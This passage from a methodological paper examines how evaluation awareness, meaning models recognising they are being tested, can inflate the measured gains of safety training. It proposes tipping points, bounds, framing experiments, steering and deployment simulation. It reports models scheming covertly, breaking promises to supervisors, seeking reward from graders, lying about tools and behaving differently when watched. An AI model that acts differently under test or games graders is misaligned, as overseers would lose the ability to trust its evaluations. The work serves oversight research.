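which is about 38% in example A. If the trained model recognised the test in fewer than 38% of its unflagged runs, there was some real gain, whatever the hidden share was before training. With a flagged rate of 6% and no false positives, a hidden share of 38% corresponds to recognition in 42% of all runs, of which the judge caught about one case in seven. The actual hidden share is 57%, so the evaluator can't claim a gain.

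This tipping point is cautious because it assumes that the trained model never misbehaved in the hidden runs. If it misbehaved in 5% of them, as it did in the flagged runs, the tipping point rises to about 52%. Allowing for chance lowers the threshold. With 900 and 940 runs left after filtering, the 95% confidence interval would include a gain of zero at a hidden share of about 22%. VanderWeele and Li recommend reporting both the amount of error that would explain away an estimate and the smaller amount that would make its confidence interval include the null value.

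The tipping point relies on monotonicity only for the untrained model, because the upper limit on the trained model's unaware rate does not depend on it. If the untrained model misbehaved more when it recognised a test, as Hacker Opus did when it saw a grader, then q_0 overstates its unaware rate. In example A, the guaranteed gain could then disappear even if the trained model had no hidden recognition. This would happen if the untrained model had recognised the test in about 8% of its unflagged runs and misbehaved in all of those runs.

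A wrong assumption can also produce an interval that excludes the correct answer. Suppose the aware rate in example A were 35% instead of 5%, and the unaware rate were still 20%, both before and after training. An evaluator who assumed monotonicity would calculate that training had made the model worse by between 4 and 46 points, when the correct answer is no change.

The assumption can fail even if recognition makes a model more careful. A model might recognise only the most extreme temptations and misbehave in 30% of them, when it would otherwise misbehave in 40%. If it misbehaves in 10% of the mild temptations, which it doesn't recognise, its aware rate is three times its unaware rate even though recognition reduces misbehaviour. Calculating the limits separately for each scenario avoids most of this problem.

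### How much recognition would explain the anti-scheming result

The published anti-scheming rates cover all runs, so the calculation uses m and a in place of q and w. If recognising the test did not raise the untrained model's rate of covert action, and training left the unaware rate unchanged, the trained model must have recognised the test in at least 1 − m_1/m_0 of its runs. This is about 97% both for o3, whose rate fell from 13% to 0.4%, and for o4-mini, whose rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. o3 stated such recognition in 4.5% of runs, so the count would have had to miss about 19 cases in 20.

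Most of the gain would remain if the undercounting were much less extreme. If the trained o3 recognised half of its tests, its rate of covert actions in unaware runs was at most 0.8%, and if it recognised 90%, the rate was at most 4%. The required 97% recognition rate is a minimum because it assumes that all the remaining covert actions happened in unaware runs. If half of them happened in runs with recognition, the required rate rises to 98.5%.

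A model seems unlikely to recognise 97% of runs as tests across more than 180 environments. When UK AISI later asked Opus 4.6, a newer model, about the institute's own simulated tests, the model identified fewer than half of them. But recognition rates could vary between scenarios. A model that notices a clue in one run of a fixed scenario will probably notice it in most other runs, so a 97% rate within a single scenario would not be surprising.

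Covert action may also be unevenly distributed across runs, which the overall figure does not show. Suppose all of o3's covert actions came from a quarter of the runs, where its rate was 52% before training and 1.6% after. For recognition to explain the fall, the trained model would still have to recognise 97% of the tests in that quarter, but these are only about 24% of all runs. In the extreme case, the model recognises exactly the runs that would otherwise have contained covert action. It would then need to recognise only 12.6% of all runs, and the judge would have caught more than a third of these runs.

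The extreme case is unlikely, because recognition would have to occur in almost exactly the runs where the model would otherwise have acted covertly. Some overlap is plausible, since an obvious opportunity to deceive is itself a clue that the situation is a test. The 97% is therefore strong evidence against recognition as the whole explanation only if covert actions were spread widely across the environments. Misbehaviour rates for each environment, before and after training, would let readers calculate a separate tipping point for each.

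### Limits on the change in recognition

VanderWeele and Li worked out how different the measurement error must be in two groups to explain away an observed effect on an outcome. For a count of stated recognition, the "treatment" is safety training and the "outcome" is recognition. Their theorem therefore limits how far training changed recognition. It does not limit how far training changed behaviour, and the misbehaviour rate appears nowhere in it. In the notation used here, the theorem has two parts:

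If a_1 ≥ a_0, then a_1/a_0 ≥ (v_1/v_0) / max(s_1/s_0, f_1/f_0)

If a_1 ≤ a_0, then a_1/a_0 ≤ (v_1/v_0) / min(s_1/s_0, f_1/f_0)

As a corollary, if the flagged rate changed but true recognition did not, then the sensitivity or the false-positive rate must have changed in the same direction by at least the same factor. This is because, when recognition is constant, v_1/v_0 is a weighted average of s_1/s_0 and f_1/f_0, so it must lie between them.

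As noted earlier, a doubling of the judge's sensitivity could explain o3's higher flagged rate without any real rise in recognition. For o4-mini, whose flagged rate rose from 0.9% to 5.5%, sensitivity would have to have grown about sixfold. Since sensitivity can't exceed 100%, the judge would have to have detected at most 16% of the cases in which the untrained o4-mini recognised the evaluation. A real rise in recognition is therefore somewhat better supported for o4-mini than for o3.

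False positives could reverse the direction of the change in recognition. Jiang and Ding show that a corrected effect can have the opposite sign to the observed one when the errors differ between groups. o3's flagged rate rose by 2.2 points. If the false-positive rate rose by more than that, and the gap between sensitivity and the false-positive rate stayed the same, o3's true recognition fell.

These are modest amounts of error. In VanderWeele and Li's comparison, an unmeasured confounder would need an association of 1.43 with both treatment and outcome to explain away a risk ratio of 1.1, whereas a measurement error that differs between the groups by a factor of 1.1 is enough.

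According to Anthropic, spontaneous mentions of evaluation fell from 11.0% of interactions with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6, a ratio of 0.21. The two models could have recognised the tests equally often if sensitivity had fallen to about a fifth of its former value. If the models answered accurately when asked, recognition rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, and sensitivity must have fallen to about 6%.

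The 6% depends only on the ratio between the two models' answers, so it would stay the same if the question missed the same proportion of recognition in both models. It would change if one model had a lower threshold than the other for answering "evaluation". Using the earlier estimate of 22% for Opus 4.6 at Opus 4.5's threshold raises the figure to about 12%. The answers are not reliable enough to choose between 6% and 12%.

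The ratio of flagged rates also depends on the test. In the system card, Opus 4.5 mentioned evaluation almost as often as Sonnet 4.5, with a ratio of 0.96. In the case study by Souly and colleagues, which used a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, the rates without reasoning were 12.7% for Opus 4.5 and 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5, a ratio of 0.48. The ratio was almost the same with reasoning. An evaluator using the system card would therefore see almost no fall to explain. For undercounting to explain the whole fall in the case study, sensitivity would have to have halved.

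Even a reliable limit on a_1/a_0 does not determine the size of the effect on the measured gain. If recognition has the same effect on behaviour in both models, doubling the recognition rate from 40% to 80% adds eight times as much to the apparent gain as doubling it from 5% to 10%.

A second theorem by VanderWeele and Li fits the behavioural case more closely, because it covers an exposure whose measurement depends on the outcome. They illustrate it with a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru, in which those who reported low social support had 1.51 times the odds of depression during pregnancy. Depression may have affected how the women reported support. Under certain conditions on the errors, it would have to change the odds of reporting support by a factor of at least 1.51 to explain the whole association, but only by a factor of 1.03 for the confidence interval to include no effect.

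The equivalent for a language model is that its chance of mentioning the test depends on what it goes on to do. Qwen3-32B refused in 79.8% of supposed safety tests and 34.7% of unflagged runs, an odds ratio of about 7.4. Under the same conditions, refusing would have to multiply the odds of mentioning a safety test by at least 7.4 to create this association by itself. That is much harder to believe than a factor of 1.51. But the calculation covers only errors in the flag, and some of the gap between the two groups comes from differences between the prompts.

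### Drawing the error rates from ranges

Probabilistic bias analysis, a method from epidemiology, varies all the unknowns together, whereas a tipping-point analysis varies one at a time. The evaluator states a plausible range for each unknown (here the sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the recognition effect, separately for each model), and a computer draws a value from each range. It uses those values to correct the flagged rates, which gives a_0 and a_1, then adds a_T·d_T to each headline rate to find the unaware rates, and subtracts one unaware rate from the other. Repeating this thousands of times produces a distribution of unaware gains. A full analysis also redraws the observed rates each time to allow for chance.

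Some ranges can come from data. When Donnelly and colleagues checked the judge, the human reader rejected three of 35 flags, which is consistent with 2% to 23% of flags being wrong. If the same range applied to a model with 6% of runs flagged, mistaken flags would make up 0.1% to 1.4% of its runs. Sensitivity is much harder to estimate. When the same judge reads both models, its sensitivities before and after training are probably related, so it makes more sense to draw the sensitivity before training and the ratio s_1/s_0 than to draw the two sensitivities independently.

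The table shows the unaware gain in example A for some fixed values, assuming no false positives, a sensitivity of 50% before training, and the same recognition effect in both models. The raw gain is 6 points.

| Recognition effect, in points | s_1 = 50% | s_1 = 20% | s_1 = 10% | s_1 = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
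| 15 | impossible | 4.5 | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| 20 | impossible | impossible | −2.0 | −5.0 |

The impossible combinations would give the trained model a negative misbehaviour rate in aware runs, so an analysis should discard them. Suppose two analysts draw the recognition effect evenly from 10 to 20 points. If one draws the sensitivity after training from 10% to 50%, 97% of the possible combinations show a gain, but if the other draws it from 6% to 15%, only 56% of them do. Both analysts' ranges include the true values, a sensitivity of 10% and an effect of 15 points, at which there is no gain.

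The analyst with the wider range has to discard more than half of the drawn combinations, while the other discards about 2%. A high rejection rate shows that much of the range conflicts with the data, although it doesn't prove that the range is wrong. An evaluator should report that rate along with the distribution.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) addresses a similar problem. It examines whether crashes involving pregnant women are more severe, using police reports that may mention pregnancy more often when a crash is serious. It calculates the association for a grid of possible rates at which officers recorded pregnancies, instead of assuming one rate, so that readers can pick the part of the grid they find credible.

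It also describes a mistake that evaluators could easily repeat. Giving extra weight to the recorded pregnancies makes the bias look negligible, because the unrecorded ones are still counted among the women who weren't pregnant. Similarly, if an evaluator in example A multiplied the trained model's 60 flagged runs by ten but still treated all 940 unflagged runs as unaware, the estimated unaware rate would stay at 11.4%. It reaches the correct 20% only when the evaluator moves 540 of those runs, and the misbehaviour in them, to the aware group.

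### When the error depends on behaviour

Imai and Yamamoto (2010), in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*, studied an experiment in which the outcome could have affected how its cause was measured. In 2004, São Tomé and Príncipe held a national forum where citizens discussed public spending in small groups. The organisers randomly assigned discussion leaders to 148 groups, and researchers wanted to know whether leaders steered their groups towards their own preferences. But the leaders reported those preferences about a week after the meetings, by which time their groups might have persuaded them. Some leaders may also have claimed to agree with the result to look influential.

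Random assignment did not solve this problem. Imai and Yamamoto assumed only that the reports carried some information about the leaders' original views. For the choice between improving village roads and improving roads between major centres, a simple comparison put the effect of a leader's preference at +19 percentage points, but under this assumption it could be anything from −86 to +100. Stronger assumptions about why leaders misreported narrowed the interval, but it still included zero. Under the strongest assumptions, the simple comparison gave the highest possible value, so it could not understate the effect, whereas the usual bias is towards no effect.

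Outside information helped more. In a survey before the forum, 19% of citizens had preferred roads between major centres. If the same was true of the leaders, the effect was between −75 and −46 points, opposite in sign to the simple comparison. Imai and Yamamoto call that assumption tenuous, since leaders may differ from other citizens. An evaluator could similarly use an estimate of how often the model recognises tests, even without knowing in which runs it does. For instance, good evidence that the trained o3 recognised at most 80% of its tests would mean that its unaware rate was at most 2%.

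Imai and Yamamoto also calculated how much misreporting each conclusion could withstand. For the question about clinics versus hospitals, the apparent effect was 50 points, and the finding that leaders had a positive influence held if the total probability of misreporting was at most 14.2%. For primary versus secondary education, the apparent effect was 35 points and the limit was 24.6%. For two other questions, the limits were 5.6% and 0.2%. The largest effect was therefore not the most robust, and evaluators shouldn't assume that the largest gain in a suite of safety tests is the least likely to come from recognition.

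Their formulas don't apply directly here, because nobody assigns recognition to runs at random. The forum is still a useful parallel for a model that mentions a test mainly when it goes on to behave well.

### Whether the chosen ranges decide the answer

A sceptic could say that these methods only move the guesswork into the choice of sensitivities. The two analysts in example A looked at the same data but had very different confidence in the training, only because they considered different sensitivities plausible. A developer that wanted to report a success could choose a range of sensitivities that produces one.

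Horowitz and Manski considered the related complaint that their method forces the analyst to specify a maximum error rate, while an ordinary estimate does not. They did not find it compelling, because without such a maximum nobody can say how far the ordinary estimate might be from the truth, so its usefulness is unclear. An evaluator who reports the raw gain as the unaware gain also makes an assumption, namely that recognition contributed equally to both models' rates (a_1·d_1 = a_0·d_0). Reporting the filtered gain instead assumes the same with w in place of a. These assumptions are much narrower than any of the ranges above, and evaluators usually leave them unstated.

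This answers the complaint about bounds better than the complaint about probabilities. Bounds show everything the assumptions allow, but the 97% and the 56% also depend on treating every value within a range as equally likely, and there was no evidence for that. Evaluators can make selective choices harder by fixing the ranges before they see the misbehaviour rates and by publishing the whole grid. A tipping point requires no range, and readers who disagree about how often a model recognises tests can each compare it with their own estimate. In example A, they would have to decide, without being able to settle it from the count of statements, whether the trained model could have recognised the test in 38% of its unflagged runs.

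## Study designs that rely less on the count

With a tipping point, readers must still judge whether a model could have recognised that many tests, but other study designs can replace part of that judgement with data. Telling a model whether it is being tested, or altering its activations or beliefs, can show how recognition affects its behaviour. Under some conditions, telling the model also removes the need to know the judge's sensitivity. Replaying real conversations comes closest to measuring the unaware rate directly, because these conversations give a model little reason to suspect a test.

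### Telling models at random that a run is a test

In a randomised framing design, the evaluator adds a line to each prompt stating either that the run is a test or that it is real use, chosen at random so that both versions cover the same mix of prompts. The evaluator does this with the model before and after training and compares the effect of the line.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried a small version of this design on Olmo 3 7B. They presented each of 20 requests in three ways: as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, and as a standalone request. With two wordings of each request and seven samples per prompt, they collected 840 responses each from the base model and the fully trained one. The table shows how often the models complied harmfully.

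| Request introduced as | Base model | Trained model | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 26.1% | 3.6% | 22.5 |
| Live user message | 20.4% | 7.1% | 13.3 |
| Standalone request | 19.6% | 6.4% | 13.2 |

The measured gain was about 70% larger with the evaluation line than with the live-user line. Telling the models they were in an evaluation made the base model comply more often and the trained model comply less often.

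Twenty requests are too few to rely on, and one of them produced 29 of the trained model's 48 harmful responses. The extra fall in harmful responses under the evaluation line was significant in the main analysis (p = 0.025), but not when Burnat and Davidson resampled the requests (p = 0.18). They estimate that a study would need about 440 requests to reliably detect the trained model's difference between the evaluation and live-user lines. The training included much more than safety training, and the words "safety evaluation" may remind a model of safety as well as of being tested.

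*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that lines about reality or grading reduced compliance by 5 to 6 points, while calling a request hypothetical raised it by 30 points in mid-sized base models. It recommends reporting the effect of each kind of line separately, including its direction.

### Whether the models believe the line

If a model always believed the line, the evaluator could read the unaware rate directly from the runs described as real use. But a model may think that a prompt announcing real use is exactly what a tester would write. Let a^E_T be the recognition rate when the prompt announces a test and a^R_T the rate when it announces real use. If the line affects behaviour only through recognition, it changes the misbehaviour rate by

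(a^E_T − a^R_T)·d_T

A smaller effect after training could therefore mean that d has fallen, or that the trained model pays less attention to the line.

The effect of a line in the prompt on recognition varies widely between tests. In the section-sign organism built by Donnelly and colleagues, announcing an evaluation made the sign far more common on HarmBench but had almost no effect in the blackmail scenarios. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, the share of runs with the sign rose from zero to 6.3%. The sign is an imperfect measure of belief, but these results suggest that a line in the prompt may have little effect in the complex scenarios used to test for sabotage and deception.

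The flagged rates can help, even if the judge misses most recognition. Suppose there are no false positives and the judge's sensitivity for a given model is the same whichever line the prompt contains. Changing the line then changes the flagged rate by s_T·(a^E_T − a^R_T). Dividing the change in misbehaviour by this gives d_T/s_T, and multiplying that by the ordinary flagged rate, s_T·a_T, gives a_T·d_T. Sensitivity cancels out, as does the extent to which the model believes the line. The unaware rate is

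r^U_T = m_T + v_T·(fall in misbehaviour ÷ rise in flagged rate)

where the fall and the rise compare runs described as tests with runs described as real use. The table applies this to invented example A. It assumes that both models recognise 90% of the runs described as tests, and that the untrained model suspects a test in 10% of the runs described as real use and the trained model in 40%.

| Example A (invented) | Before training | After training |
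|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour, told it is a test | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Misbehaviour, told it is real use | 18.5% | 14.0% |
| Flagged, told it is a test | 45% | 9% |
| Flagged, told it is real use | 5% | 4% |
| Misbehaviour and flagged rate, no line | 17% and 10% | 11% and 6% |
| Unaware rate from the formula | 20% | 20% |

Comparing only the runs described as real use would show a gain of 4.5 points, because the trained model often disbelieves the description. The formula gives the correct gain of zero. If both models had believed the descriptions equally, the ratio of their changes in flagged rate would also have equaled the ratio of their sensitivities.

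Statisticians call a random nudge of this kind an instrument. Jiang and Ding's correction cannot be used for safety training because of an assumption that is more plausible for a single line about testing.

The formula's weak point is that a model told it is in a test may have less reason to remark on it. If the trained model mentioned the test in 7% of such cases instead of 10%, the estimate of its unaware rate would rise from 20% to about 31%, and training would seem to have done harm. Low sensitivity also makes the result noisy. With 1,000 runs for each line, chance variation in the flagged rates alone would spread the trained model's estimate over a range of about 17% to 27%.

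### Steering the model towards real use

Steering changes a model's activations directly, so it doesn't depend on whether the model believes what it reads. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues steered the type-hint organism. According to Donnelly and colleagues, pushing its activations towards deployment reduced its use of type hints. The organism is a good test case because researchers know how it should behave in deployment and can check whether steering restores that behaviour, which they can't do with an ordinary model.

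In a before-and-after comparison, an evaluator would steer both models and measure how much misbehaviour returns. But the same steering strength can affect the two models differently. Heidari and colleagues scaled the strength to the average size of a model's activations and measured how much steering towards evaluation increased statements about being tested. The effect grew through successive training stages in the 7B Olmo model, but in the 32B model it was strongest at the base stage, fell after fine-tuning and then partly recovered.

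Suppose that both models recognise 60% of their tests, and that recognising a test lowers each model's misbehaviour rate by 15 percentage points. If steering removes all recognition from the untrained model but only a third of it from the trained one, misbehaviour rises by 9 points before training and 3 points after it. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that training had made the model less dependent on recognising tests.

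A fairer comparison would increase the steering strength in each model until misbehaviour stops rising, then compare the levels of misbehaviour reached. The best layers and strengths may differ even between steering directions in one model. Donnelly and colleagues got the best results by steering towards evaluation at layers 8 to 28, at 10% of the activations' size per layer, and towards deployment at layers 20 to 40, at 12%.

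The model may break down before it reaches a plateau. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, some combinations of layer and strength made Qwen3-32B return empty responses, and *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) warns that strong steering can produce random text. In the same paper, steering GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy features raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with scheming features. Directions with different labels can therefore affect awareness similarly, and a direction labelled "evaluation" may likewise change more than recognition. An evaluator can check for this by also steering both models on ordinary user requests. If misbehaviour rises there too, steering has probably removed some general caution.

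### Teaching copies opposite beliefs about the grader

Some models behave well in tests because they expect a grader to reward good behaviour. Contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning measures how much a model's behaviour depends on what it expects a grader to reward. The researcher makes two copies of a model and trains each further on a different set of invented articles and papers. One set describes a grader that rewards a particular behaviour, and the other describes a grader that rewards the opposite. Each set also describes another authority, such as the developer's leadership, that wants the reverse of what the grader wants. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows how strongly the model favours the grader's preferences over the other authority's.

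Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applied the method to checkpoints from o3's capability training. They planted the beliefs through training because a capable model may treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated such a preference as a test and wrote the code the user wanted instead of using the style the grader supposedly rewarded.

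In one scenario, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish its task without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise in 87% of runs when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during capability training.

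In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, so comparing the copies with each other is more informative than comparing either copy with the original.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's summary for OpenAI, describes tests of the method on models with known dispositions. The team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. The gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

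Unequal doses are a problem here too, because one checkpoint may learn the documents better than another. The gaps between pairs of authorities that excluded the grader stayed small throughout o3's training, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a model with no preference between two authorities would show no gap however well it learned the documents.

The o3 checkpoints had not been through safety training, so these results don't show how safety training changes the gap. An evaluator could find out by applying the method before and after safety training. Suppose the training stops a model from breaking promises in ordinary tests. If a copy of the trained model starts breaking them again once it believes that graders reward finished tasks, the training has mostly taught the model what graders want, and good test results would be a poor guide to situations where it doesn't expect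 to be graded. If the copy still keeps its promises, the model's honesty probably doesn't depend on the grader.

Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence for this worry from the anti-scheming study, where training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. Without counting statements, the method helps explain why d might be large. It doesn't estimate d, because a model can respond to a belief about graders without recognising a particular test.

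### Replaying real conversations

The designs above estimate how recognition or beliefs about grading affect behaviour in artificial tests. Deployment simulation instead uses situations that rarely look like tests. OpenAI shared a version of it in June 2026, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation after a user message, and had a new model write the next response. An LLM judge checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tools. Once the new model was in use, the same judge checked its real responses so that the team could score its forecasts.

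Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while a set of difficult prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour predicted seven.

Exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming the model would behave like GPT-5.2. It forecast 198 lies about tools per 100,000 responses, close to the actual 207 and far from GPT-5.2's 65. But it forecast only 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000, when the actual figure was 35.2. In these cases, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and the real environment, not from changes in what users asked. Comparing two checkpoints on the same conversations avoids errors from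 changing prompts, but flaws in the simulated environment remain.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways.

| | Real use | Simulated deployment | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| Stated awareness of an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Reasoning about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

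If GPT-5.2 recognised a test in 5% of simulated conversations, its unaware rate could be at most about one-twentieth higher than its headline rate. Recognition would then matter very little, however sensitive the judge is.

The last column also matters for the anti-scheming result, because the scheming tests came from that study. The 97% recognition rate needed to explain o3's whole improvement seemed unlikely, partly because Opus 4.6 identified fewer than half of a different set of tests. But GPT-5.2 identified nearly all of the anti-scheming study's tests. In eight of the fifteen scheming tests, it never stated that it was in an alignment test, but when asked, it classified over 99% of the runs from each of those eight as tests.

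GPT-5.2 is a newer model than o3, and it answered in a fresh context where it could read the whole run. Its success shows that the tests are easy to identify, but it doesn't show that o3 recognised them while working. Even so, the 97% tipping point is less reassuring than it seemed.

Deployment simulation can't easily show whether safety training reduced scheming, because ordinary conversations seldom give a model reason to scheme. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. The method is better suited to measuring reductions in common misbehaviour.

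It may also reintroduce the undercount in another form. For categories such as fabricated facts, the judge searches the model's reasoning for signs that the model knows its answer is false. As in the anti-scheming study, the rate could fall only because the model writes less down. An evaluator can check for this by having the judge score both checkpoints with and without access to the reasoning.

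### Simulated tools and public conversations

Simulating an agent's session takes more than the text of the conversation, because the agent's tools read and change files, websites and other systems. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell the simulated runs from real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these resources and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

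OpenAI has since warned that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal the simulation and change a model's behaviour, and that newer models are getting better at noticing them. In a before-and-after comparison, the trained model might notice more of these inconsistencies than the untrained one. The evaluator should therefore measure how often each model recognises the simulation, instead of assuming that a realistic task keeps that rate low.

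Outside researchers can run a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with each of five OpenAI models. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. Errors were much larger for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks. In the related tests by Williams and colleagues, WildChat predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but not accurate enough to confirm the effect of a single round of training.

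WildChat also contains apparent tests, because many people used the free service to probe the models. When Donnelly and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B on WildChat prompts, it wrote in 9.5% of runs that the user meant to evaluate it, compared with 14.0% on HarmBench.

### A reporting template

A report on safety training should show how the apparent gain depends on the evaluation awareness the count missed. The table does this for example A, with 1,000 ordinary runs per model. All the numbers are invented.

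| Item | Entry for example A |
|---|---|
| Headline rates | 17% before, 11% after; gain of 6 points (95% interval 3 to 9) |
| Flagged rates | 10% before, 6% after |
| Filtered rates | 18.3% before, 11.4% after; gain of 7 points |
| Second measurement on both models | Told it is real use: 18.5% before, 14.0% after. Told it is a test: 6.5% in both |
| Assumed ranges | Sensitivity at least 50% before and 10% after; no false positives; recognition never goes with more misbehaviour |
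| Bounds on the unaware gain | −8.4 to 9.2 points |
| Tipping point | Hidden recognition in 38% of the trained model's unflagged runs, or 22% allowing for chance |

The framing experiment shows that both models misbehave much less when told they are in a test, so hidden recognition could matter. A reader who saw only the first three rows would probably conclude that training had worked and that recognition was not responsible. Because the bounds include zero, the evaluator can report that misbehaviour in the tests fell by 6 points, but not that the model behaves better when it doesn't recognise a test.

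A study should report the headline and flagged rates separately for each scenario. It should also break down the flagged rates by what the model thinks the test is for, as Zhuang and Aranguri did for Qwen3-32B.

Williams and colleagues set a precedent for fixing the assumed ranges in advance. They registered their forecasts, which lets readers see how later corrections affected the results. After the team fixed a mistake in the forecasts from the set of difficult prompts, the p-value for the simulation's advantage over those forecasts rose from 0.006 to 0.047.

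Developers already publish some of these items. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system cards describe tests of whether the models bypass restrictions, mislead users or take improper actions. Donnelly and colleagues note that system cards also commonly include how often models say they recognise a test. Second measurements are reported less consistently. The Opus 4.6 card includes readings of the model's activations and its answers to questions about its tests, but not the details needed to calculate error rates from either. Published accounts of these cards mention no assumed ranges, bounds or tipping points.

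The Opus 4.6 card also compares separate releases. To isolate the effect of safety training, the developer would have to run the same measurements on the checkpoint from just before that training.
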